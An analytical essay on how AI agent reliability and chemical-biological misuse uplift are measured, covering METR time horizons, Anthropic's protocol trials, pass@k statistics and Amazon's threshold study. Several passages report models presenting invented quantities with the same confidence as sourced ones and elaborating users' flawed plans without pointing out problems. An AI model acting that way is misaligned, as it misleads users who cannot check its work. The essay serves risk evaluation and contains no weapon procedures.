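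METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time. It still failed one in five tasks of about 27 minutes, so a long 50% horizon doesn't make an agent dependable even on fairly short work. But multiplying its success rate on short tasks would greatly underestimate its performance on long ones. If Opus 4.5 had an independent 80% chance of completing each 27-minute stretch, it would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes only 9% of the time, compared with METR's estimate of 50%.

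These numbers are rough. The first four rows use METR's older set of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the larger set, so the last row is only a bound.

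### Does the failure rate fall, rise or stay the same?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, *k*, to the constant-rate formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

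A natural explanation for a falling failure rate is that agents can recover from mistakes. METR's staff read through failed runs for the original paper and noticed that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. An agent that has got through the first hour may also have understood the problem, which would make the second hour easier.

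Another explanation, which Ord had already raised in a 2025 footnote, is that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 30% of hard ones, with a constant failure rate in each kind. Its average is 60%. For two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, which averages 45%. A single constant failure rate for all tasks would give 36%, so the failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. The same effect explains how the mirror makers who averaged 90% per step managed to finish half the time.

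Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within a task. Under a standard statistical model, and given the shape of curve that METR fits, all three are possible when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The agents in the table are below, at or very near that limit.

If each task has its own constant failure rate, completing it twice is as hard as completing one task twice as long. The task length at which four out of four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. According to work that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so an agent's runs at the same task succeed or fail together more often than constant rates allow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) saw the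 same pattern in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. By Zhao's account, the runs in 83% of sets all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

That could mean that failures become more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord concluded. It could also mean that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty, so that an agent nearly always solves some two-hour tasks and almost never solves others. METR's description of GPT-5 fits the second explanation well. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also notes that runs launched together may share a fault, which would bias the result towards a rising failure rate. His analysis can't separate these explanations, and he concludes that researchers would need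 to observe the same task at several lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to doubt that minutes can stand in for steps. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If every extra minute added the same risk of failure, the 30-minute tasks would be much harder. They conclude that extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

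Measuring single steps doesn't remove the disagreement. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reported an average reliability of 61% per step and projected a 42% chance of success over 8 steps and 33% over 20. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives only 2%, so the projection can't assume that every case has the average reliability. A mix of very reliable and very unreliable cases would produce such a slow decline. The paper also reported that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, and advised companies to plan for lower success rates than it projected.

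For a threat chain, the best-supported finding is that repeated runs agree with each other. The 94% chance of success from three tries at a 60% step assumed that the tries were independent. If an agent always succeeds at 60% of steps and never at the other 40%, more tries add nothing, and the person needs another source of help for the steps the agent can't do. It is still unclear whether the failure rate rises or falls, and it would be a mistake to base a risk estimate on either answer.

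### High reliability and real tasks

Both sides of that dispute agree that very high reliability is poorly measured. A task with twenty necessary steps and no retries requires 96.6% reliability per step for an even chance of success, but METR publishes time horizons only for 50% and 80% success rates. METR said in its original paper that the data couldn't support a confident figure even at 95%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

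The estimated 99% horizon therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies about fifteen seconds. Ord says that METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull does, and that the data don't show which to prefer. He slightly favours the Weibull but calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

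In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliable performance at all. The objection holds for an engineer who needs software to work every time, but it is weaker for misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm once may accept odds that no business would.

METR's tasks are also more forgiving than most real projects. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, loose limits on resources and very few tasks that penalize mistakes. An agent can run a faulty program, read the error message and fix it, which makes software almost ideal for retries. A mirror maker who chips the glass can't undo it. METR's original paper found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to find relevant information themselves. Success on software tasks therefore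 probably overstates how well the same agent would do in a long project where errors have serious consequences or are hard to see.

Data from inside AI companies support this. Naam reports that agents reached 80% success on real work at a task length of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Both figures are far below the four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since METR times people who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The rest plausibly comes from the messiness of real work.

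The gap between 50% and 80% success on any given task may not last long. In METR's data, the two horizons have grown at about the same pace, so the 80% horizon reaches a given length some time after the 50% horizon does. When the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it needs two doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. Ord put that at 14 months in 2025, when horizons were doubling every 7 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4 months for METR's original plot, which would make the delay 8 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99% would take a little over a year if failure rates were constant. An argument that a model is safe because it fails too often over many steps should therefore include a date.

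The trend is firmest for tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers public models and their use in AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless in every case. Someone who relied on a model for such a step would have to recognise the bad work unaided before a retry could help.

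## How accurate a plan must be

It would be unethical to let volunteers attempt a real attack, so many trials of AI misuse have asked people to write a plan, which experts then grade. A plan's accuracy is the share of its statements that are correct, and its completeness is the share of the necessary items it covers. For example, a plan for making a telescope mirror that consists only of "grind the glass to a curve" is accurate but almost useless because it is so incomplete.

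Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of items with points for each. They can add up the points or count critical failures, which are errors or omissions that would each stop the plan from working. The two methods can rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose two beginners, Ana and Ben, each use a chatbot to help write a plan for a mirror. A grader marks both plans on ten items worth ten points each.

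| Item | Would an error ruin the mirror? | Ana's plan | Ben's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of glass | yes | right | right |
| Depth of the curve | yes | right | right |
| Order of the grinding stages | yes | right | right |
| How to read the shape test | yes | wrong | right |
| Cleaning before coating | yes | right | right |
| Thickness of the coating | yes | right | right |
| Brand of polish | no | right | wrong |
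| Hours of work | no | right | wrong |
| Cost of tools | no | right | wrong |
| Storage of the finished mirror | no | wrong | wrong |

Ana scores 80% and Ben 60%. Ben will overspend and finish late, but he will have a working mirror. If Ana follows her plan as written, she will polish the glass toward the wrong curve and fail.

To put this in symbols, let *x* be 1 for an item that is right and 0 for one that is wrong, and number the six critical items first:

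score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) ÷ 10

plan works = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₆

A good answer about cost can make up for a bad one about the shape test when the scores are added, but not when they are multiplied. A plan that scores anywhere from 60% to 90% on this rubric might work or might be certain to fail.

### Mistakes that a beginner can't see

Ana could still save her mirror if she noticed the mistake, but nothing in the plan marks the passage about the shape test as less trustworthy than the passage about glass. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 ran into this problem. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, that Mythos 5 presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from nearby values or invented them. The testers could tell the difference only by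 redoing the calculations, which a novice usually can't do.

Beginners may also overestimate how much help they got. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. According to Anthropic, one of them cautioned that they might have had this impression partly because errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field. A later trial with Mythos 5 seems to support that caution. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of their plans, but graders who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in all of them.

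Two people can get plans of very different accuracy from the same model if only one of them knows how to challenge it. Mythos 5.1 tended to give its testers optimistic first plans and to revise them readily when challenged. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

A model may also leave the user's own mistakes in the plan. Graders of plans written with Mythos Preview found cases where a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without pointing out the problem. Mythos 5 often carried out requests even after detecting flaws in them. If Ana asked for a plan that skipped the shape test and the chatbot complied, she would get detailed instructions for a mirror that probably wouldn't focus.

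Errors are much easier to find when a person can check each item separately. If exactly four items in an 18-item plan are wrong, 18 checks are enough to find them. If the person can only test whether the finished product works, the four wrong items could be any of 3,060 possible sets.

### The first planning trials

The earliest well-known planning trials found that chatbots had little effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams plan hypothetical biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use a chatbot. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups, with a p-value of 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

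With only 15 teams, the study could have missed a substantial effect. Even if the teams were split as evenly as possible, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average team with a chatbot outperformed more than nine in ten of the teams without one. The study is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect in 2023, but not against a moderate one.

In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and OpenAI randomly gave some of each group access to GPT-4. Graders scored accuracy and completeness separately, each out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and the differences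 were not statistically significant.

Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results can't reassure anyone about a model from 2026. Their designs are still useful, particularly OpenAI's separate scores for accuracy and completeness.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, with only the internet, averaged 25% on the rubric. Users of Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, which was below its threshold of 2.8. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

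Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift and released Opus 4 with stricter protections. This was sensible because the result depended on a small margin. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have reached 2.8 without any change in the model.

The 2.53 is also a ratio of average scores. A ratio of success rates would be zero divided by zero, because no participant in any group produced a working plan. In the mirror example, a chatbot that moved someone from Ben's plan to Ana's would show an uplift of 1.33, even though Ben's plan works and Ana's is certain to fail.

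### Counting critical failures

Another of Anthropic's trials, designed by Deloitte Consulting, directly counts decisive errors. The participants are biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence. They write a complete protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a difficult virology task that scientists have already published. The rubric has 96 points and 18 critical items, and an error in any of the 18 would guarantee that the whole procedure fails.

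The last column of the table shows the chance that a plan would have no critical failures, calculated from Anthropic's averages by assuming that errors are independent and equally likely at all 18 items.

| Model that participants used | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 0.001% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
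| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | 0.7% |

The internet-only group did much worse than any of these, averaging 11.6 critical failures according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki entry about the model. That figure is probably approximate, since the entry also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic gives 6.6.

Total scores don't always reflect changes in critical failures. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the average score rose only from 50% to 52%, while average critical failures fell from 8.4 to 6.6.

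Anthropic originally treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or a quarter of the 18 items, as a warning. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company lowered the threshold to 1.8, or a tenth of the items. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it thought the stricter figure better represented the bottlenecks people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work.

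Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have met the original threshold of 4.5, but it missed the new threshold of 1.8 by a wide margin. Anthropic had announced the change before it published this result, although the change may look as if it was made to keep the model from meeting the threshold. The arithmetic also supports the change. If errors were independent, a plan would have a 0.6% chance of containing no critical failures at an average of 4.5, compared with 15% at an average of 1.8. For an even chance, the writer would have to get each critical item right 96% of the time, or average about 0.7 critical failures. A model would therefore reach Anthropic's current threshold well before most of its plans worked.

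The errors may not have been independent, however. In the Mythos Preview group, only two of the 12 participants had fewer than four critical failures, whereas about four would have if the errors were independent. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, and these all had between three and five critical failures. Such similar counts suggest that many plans failed at the same hard items, though the groups are too small to be sure. If that is right, progress on the easier items wouldn't lead to a working plan, but a model that learned to handle a few of the hard ones could remove several critical failures from nearly every plan.

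The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it, so they apparently corrected few of its mistakes despite their training. A novice would probably correct even fewer.

The trial is less reliable for comparing one model with the next. Users of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic called its strongest biology model at the time, averaged one more critical failure than users of Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggested that the time allowed might explain some of the differences, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain a good deal. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview users did significantly better than the internet-only group, but claimed only a better average than the Opus 4.6 group. The best plan in both the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups had two critical failures.

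### Trials of later models

Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5 didn't include the protocol trial. The omission also applies to Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 don't include a count of critical failures either.

Anthropic's general explanation is that it may examine a threshold in less detail once it has the protections that crossing it would require. The protocol trial concerns a known virus, and Anthropic already treats these models as able to give substantial help with known weapons, so another failed protocol would be unlikely to persuade it to remove the protections. Anthropic may also skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance frontier capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes that model as less capable than the company's best. The commentator thezvi,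 in *Claude Opus 5*, thought Opus 5 was weaker on the most worrying biological tasks, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training.

This is a reasonable way to decide on protections, but it leaves outsiders without a useful series of measurements. If the protections fail, as they did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, it matters a great deal whether a typical plan has four critical failures or one.

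Product benchmarks can't replace the missing counts. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later model, lists results for a protein design task. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. These figures show progress on one kind of task, but someone who improves at one step of a plan might still get another step wrong.

The newer human trials focus on novel weapons and on whether a model can replace rare expertise. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to write plans for a catastrophic attack. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders found it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan qualified. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced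 user of language models. Their plans all had critical gaps too.

Experts get better plans out of the same models. Most of the experts who tested Mythos Preview could use it to develop a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. One complained that it had suggested technical solutions that "would actually guarantee failure". An expert can discard such suggestions, but a novice might build the whole plan around them. The experts were rating their own plans, so the ratings may be generous.

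The strongest evidence that a model can replace missing expertise comes from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and three had only a general microbiologist. Using Mythos 5, two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours to do work that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

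Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better overall, although the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The specialists' advantage came from spotting technical details that others missed, including a trade-off the model hadn't mentioned.

These results are worrying because the generalists came close to the specialists on a demanding task. But the generalists were trained biologists, and because every pair had the model, the exercise couldn't measure how much the model added. Graders compared the plans for quality and feasibility, and a plan can be rated above a specialist's and still have a critical failure.

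### Ratios, averages and small groups

Every uplift ratio depends on the control group's score. In the Opus 4 trial, the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given an uplift of only 4. If the control group had scored 36% or more, no model could have exceeded the threshold of 2.8. A developer could therefore make the threshold harder or easier to reach by changing how hard the rubric is.

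The size of the improvement also depends on whether one counts failures or correct items. If the internet-only group in the protocol trial averaged 11.6 critical failures, Mythos Preview cut that number by a factor of 2.7. The same result means that the number of critical items people got right rose from 6.4 to 13.7, a factor of 2.1. Both figures are correct, but either one alone could easily mislead a reader.

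Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much less capable. A fixed baseline makes cumulative gains visible. Ten successive improvements of 20% would each look modest next to the previous model, but together they would raise a score sixfold. However, a fixed baseline doesn't measure marginal risk.

Anthropic says that it isn't sure how uplift measured on a written test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. An exact-looking threshold ratio such as 2.8 therefore depends on assumptions that the trial doesn't test.

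Small groups make all these figures less certain. If none of 12 people writes a working plan, the true success rate among similar people could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The average of 4.3 critical failures makes such a high rate very unlikely for Mythos Preview. The absence of working plans would not be enough to show this on its own. Amazon has run a larger trial, with 527 teams. But human trials take so long that Anthropic runs its own on an early version of each model and relies on automated tests to show that the early version is similar enough to the released one.

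The number of graders and expert testers also matters. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. But it objected that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Two of those three thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave its help the lowest possible rating.

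Developers rarely publish the full rubrics, with good reason. A list of the 18 places where a plan is most likely to fail, with the right answer for each, would give a novice the information that the trials show novices lack. But without the rubrics, outsiders can't check whether the items are critical or whether graders apply them consistently. The outside review proposed giving an independent assessor access to the unpublished data. Anthropic could also publish how many participants had two, three or four critical failures, and whether they failed at the same items, without describing the items.

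Even a well-designed rubric can give points for the wrong things. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric gave points for, not to a real loss of ability. An expert might not need those steps written out, but a novice might, so a rubric should reflect the skill level of the person in the threat model.

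Average scores are useful even when every plan fails, because they can show that plans are getting closer to working from one model to the next. A count of working plans would stay at zero until the first success and give no warning. Treating the average as a measure of success would be a mistake, however. In a trial of creative biology with Opus 4.6, Anthropic avoided this by regarding the threshold as met only if the group with the model did significantly better than the control group and at least some participants succeeded fully. Among the 20 biologists, those with the model scored about twice as high as the others, but graders didn't broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

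Such a trial grades only the written plan. Anthropic says it can't test whether the biological designs from its pre-release evaluations would work, so a critical failure is an expert's prediction. A skilled person might find a way around an error that graders considered fatal. A protocol with a perfect score could also fail in the laboratory, because this procedure is difficult even for experts, according to Anthropic.

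## How often a model must be right

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a threat model should specify how frequently a model must give accurate information to be dangerous. "Frequently" could mean the share of questions the model answers correctly, the share of users who write a working plan, or the share of real attempts that succeed. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions about telescope mirrors correctly. Of 100 beginners who consult it, 30 might write a plan with no critical failures, and of 100 who start grinding, 5 might make a mirror that focuses. Someone told only the 90% figure would badly overestimate a beginner's chances.

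Automated tests measure the first frequency and planning trials measure the second. Nobody can ethically measure the third for weapons, so evaluators estimate it from expert judgement or records of past plots.

### From correct answers to successful users

A medical trial compared how often chatbots were right on their own with how often people using them were right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what to do. Three chatbots given the same descriptions directly named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used those chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. A control group, most of whom used a search engine or their own knowledge, did better than the chatbot users.

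Some of the loss happened during the conversation. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, partly because users left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. The rest of the loss came afterwards, when users left correct suggestions out of their final answers. Only 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users finally listed, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

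The chatbots date from 2024, and the participants role-played only briefly. A determined person might spend weeks learning to ask better questions, so the gap could be much smaller for them with a current model. But a higher test score wouldn't show that the gap had closed. Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them, and that simulated users did better than real ones.

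### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a wrong answer now and a right one a minute later. If each answer has an independent probability *p* of being right, the probability of getting at least one right answer in *k* tries is:

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 10% of the time has an 88% chance of giving at least one right answer in 20 tries. On average, two of the 20 answers will be right. A user who can't tell which are right and picks one at random still has a 10% chance of acting on a right answer.

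The difference grows quickly when several steps each need a right answer. With five steps and 20 tries at each, a user who always recognises the right answer has a 52% chance of getting through all of them, while a user who picks at random has a one in 100,000 chance.

A user who can't judge the answers could look for agreement among them. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one will stand out in a hundred tries by appearing about ten times, while each wrong one appears about once. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, asking again will only make the user more confident in the mistake.

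In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a small model, Llama 3 8B. Increasing the number of tries from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing a final answer automatically, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. At best, the accuracy of the chosen answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern. Doubling the tries from 8 to 16 raised the share of hard problems with at least one right answer from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of the chosen answer stayed at 38%.

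The results are very different when a computer can check each answer. Brown and colleagues had an open model attempt real software repairs, which automatic tests could confirm. It solved 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250. Five tries with the open model solved more of the repairs than one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, and cost about a fifth as much. A developer that judges its model by single answers might therefore underestimate what a user could do with repeated tries on a weaker one.

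More tries don't help if the model never produces a correct answer. One older family of models solved none of the programming-contest problems that Brown and colleagues set, even with 10,000 tries at each.

Most people's ability to check an answer lies somewhere between perfect recognition and guessing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of checking error. Rejecting a right answer costs only time, because the user can generate more. Accepting a wrong answer ends the search with a mistake. If a user accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, and keeps trying until one passes, then:

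P(the accepted answer is right) = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

This formula doesn't include the number of tries, so trying more times can't make up for a poor check. The table gives the results for a model that is right 10% of the time.

| Right answers the user accepts | Wrong answers the user accepts | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% |
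| 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

A user who rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one will eventually succeed. A user who accepts one in five wrong answers will act on a wrong answer two times out of three. This is one reason the same model can be much more useful to a specialist than to a novice, even if both get identical answers.

### What pass@k assumes about the user

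Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* tries pass@k. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure comes from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. If a model has made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. If 2 of 20 attempts succeeded, five attempts chosen at random from the 20 would include at least one success 45% of the time, so pass@5 is 45%.

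Using pass@k to measure what a person could do assumes that the person can recognise a success and that failures have minor consequences. Both assumptions are reasonable for a programmer with automatic tests. A best-of-*n* score drops the first assumption, because a scoring program or a person chooses one of *n* answers and the evaluator grades only that one. The score then measures the model and the chooser together, so an evaluator who used an expert to choose would learn little about what a novice could do.

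*τ-bench* (2024) introduced the opposite measure, pass^k, for work such as customer service, where an agent must succeed every time. It gives the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Two invented models show how much the choice of measure matters. Model A has a 20% chance of success on every question. Model B always answers the same 30% of questions correctly and always fails the other 70%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
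|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20% | 30% |
| pass@16 | 97% | 30% |
| pass^3 | 0.8% | 30% |

Someone with a good way to check answers and plenty of time would get far more from Model A, while someone who has to trust the first answer would do better with Model B. Training can make a model more like one or the other. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that success on a single try (pass@1) and success over many tries can move in opposite directions, so a new model could look more dangerous than its predecessor on one measure and less dangerous on the other.

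Tests of recent models show both patterns. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested coding agents and found that the share of tasks they solved in all three tries (pass^3) was a third to a half of the share they solved at least once (pass@3). *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analysis. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks of one type at least once, and 15 of those all three times. It failed all three tries on 18 tasks of another type. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra solved every task either all three times or never, so repeated tries did not increase the number of tasks it solved.

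A score of zero can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when every attempt fails, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. Yet twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Many evaluations do even less to measure uncertainty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

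### Rare answers and millions of requests

A developer might test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. An answer that appears once in a million requests will probably not appear in the test, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million requests after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such answers from small tests. They estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. In most experiments they calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, because sampling many outputs for every request is expensive. If *n* requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

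aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one of many requests produces a bad answer can be high even when no single request is likely to. Often, most of the risk comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. The researchers therefore took the ten highest probabilities in a test, converted each to a score of −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extended the line to make a forecast for a much larger number of requests.

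When the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for a warning, but a factor of ten is the difference between a request that works 5% of the time and one that works half the time. Across a wider set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

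In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific output or keyword, which is weak evidence of whether a novice could use the answer. They also assumed that people would not change their requests in response to the model's behaviour, although a real adversary would. The deployments they tested were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

Scale also matters less for a chain of steps than for a single bad answer, because the rare answers go to different people. If a project needs two one-in-a-million answers, a person who asks once for each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting both. Even a million such people would almost certainly all fail. The odds of success rise if someone finds a request that routinely produces the unwanted answer, because they can reuse or share it. Jones and colleagues separately forecast how common such requests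 are, which is probably the more important measure for threat chains.

### Amazon's threshold study

Most developers' safety frameworks don't specify how often a model must help someone succeed. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon's framework was the only one of five that explicitly made reliability a criterion for CBRN weapons. It covers models that enable non-experts to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon therefore had to define "reliably" as a number, and it tested a model against that number before release in a trial with 527 novice teams.

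To qualify for the chemical, biological or radiological part, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum. Each participant received a fictional attacker, a budget and a goal, and wrote a plan covering the stages from getting resources to carrying out the attack. The study assigned them to three groups:

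- one group planned without the model on the first day and revised the same plan with it on the second;
- one group planned without the model and then stopped;
- one group planned with the model from the start and then stopped.

Those without the model had ordinary internet search. The first day lasted six hours and the second four. Comparing first-day plans written with and without the model measures the uplift in creating a plan, while comparing the first group's two versions measures the uplift in revising one. The second comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could come partly from four more hours of work.

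At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, since facilitators had removed remarks that would have revealed this. The technical experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and the operational experts judged how likely the attacker was to succeed and to avoid being stopped. All of them also estimated the chance that the whole plan would lead to delivery of the weapon and, except in the nuclear part, to at least 100 casualties. Amazon told the technical experts to grade each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded. This gives conditional probabilities, which could be multiplied to estimate the whole plan's chance of success, but Amazon asked the experts to estimate that separately.

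Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one measure improved by at least 10% of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and both conditions held for creating and for revising plans. Under this demanding rule, a model that raised a plan's estimated chance of success from 3% to 12%, on a scale from 0 to 100%, would not count even though it quadrupled that chance. A model that greatly helped people start from scratch but didn't help them revise would not count either. This could happen, since the study found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one of the four domains.

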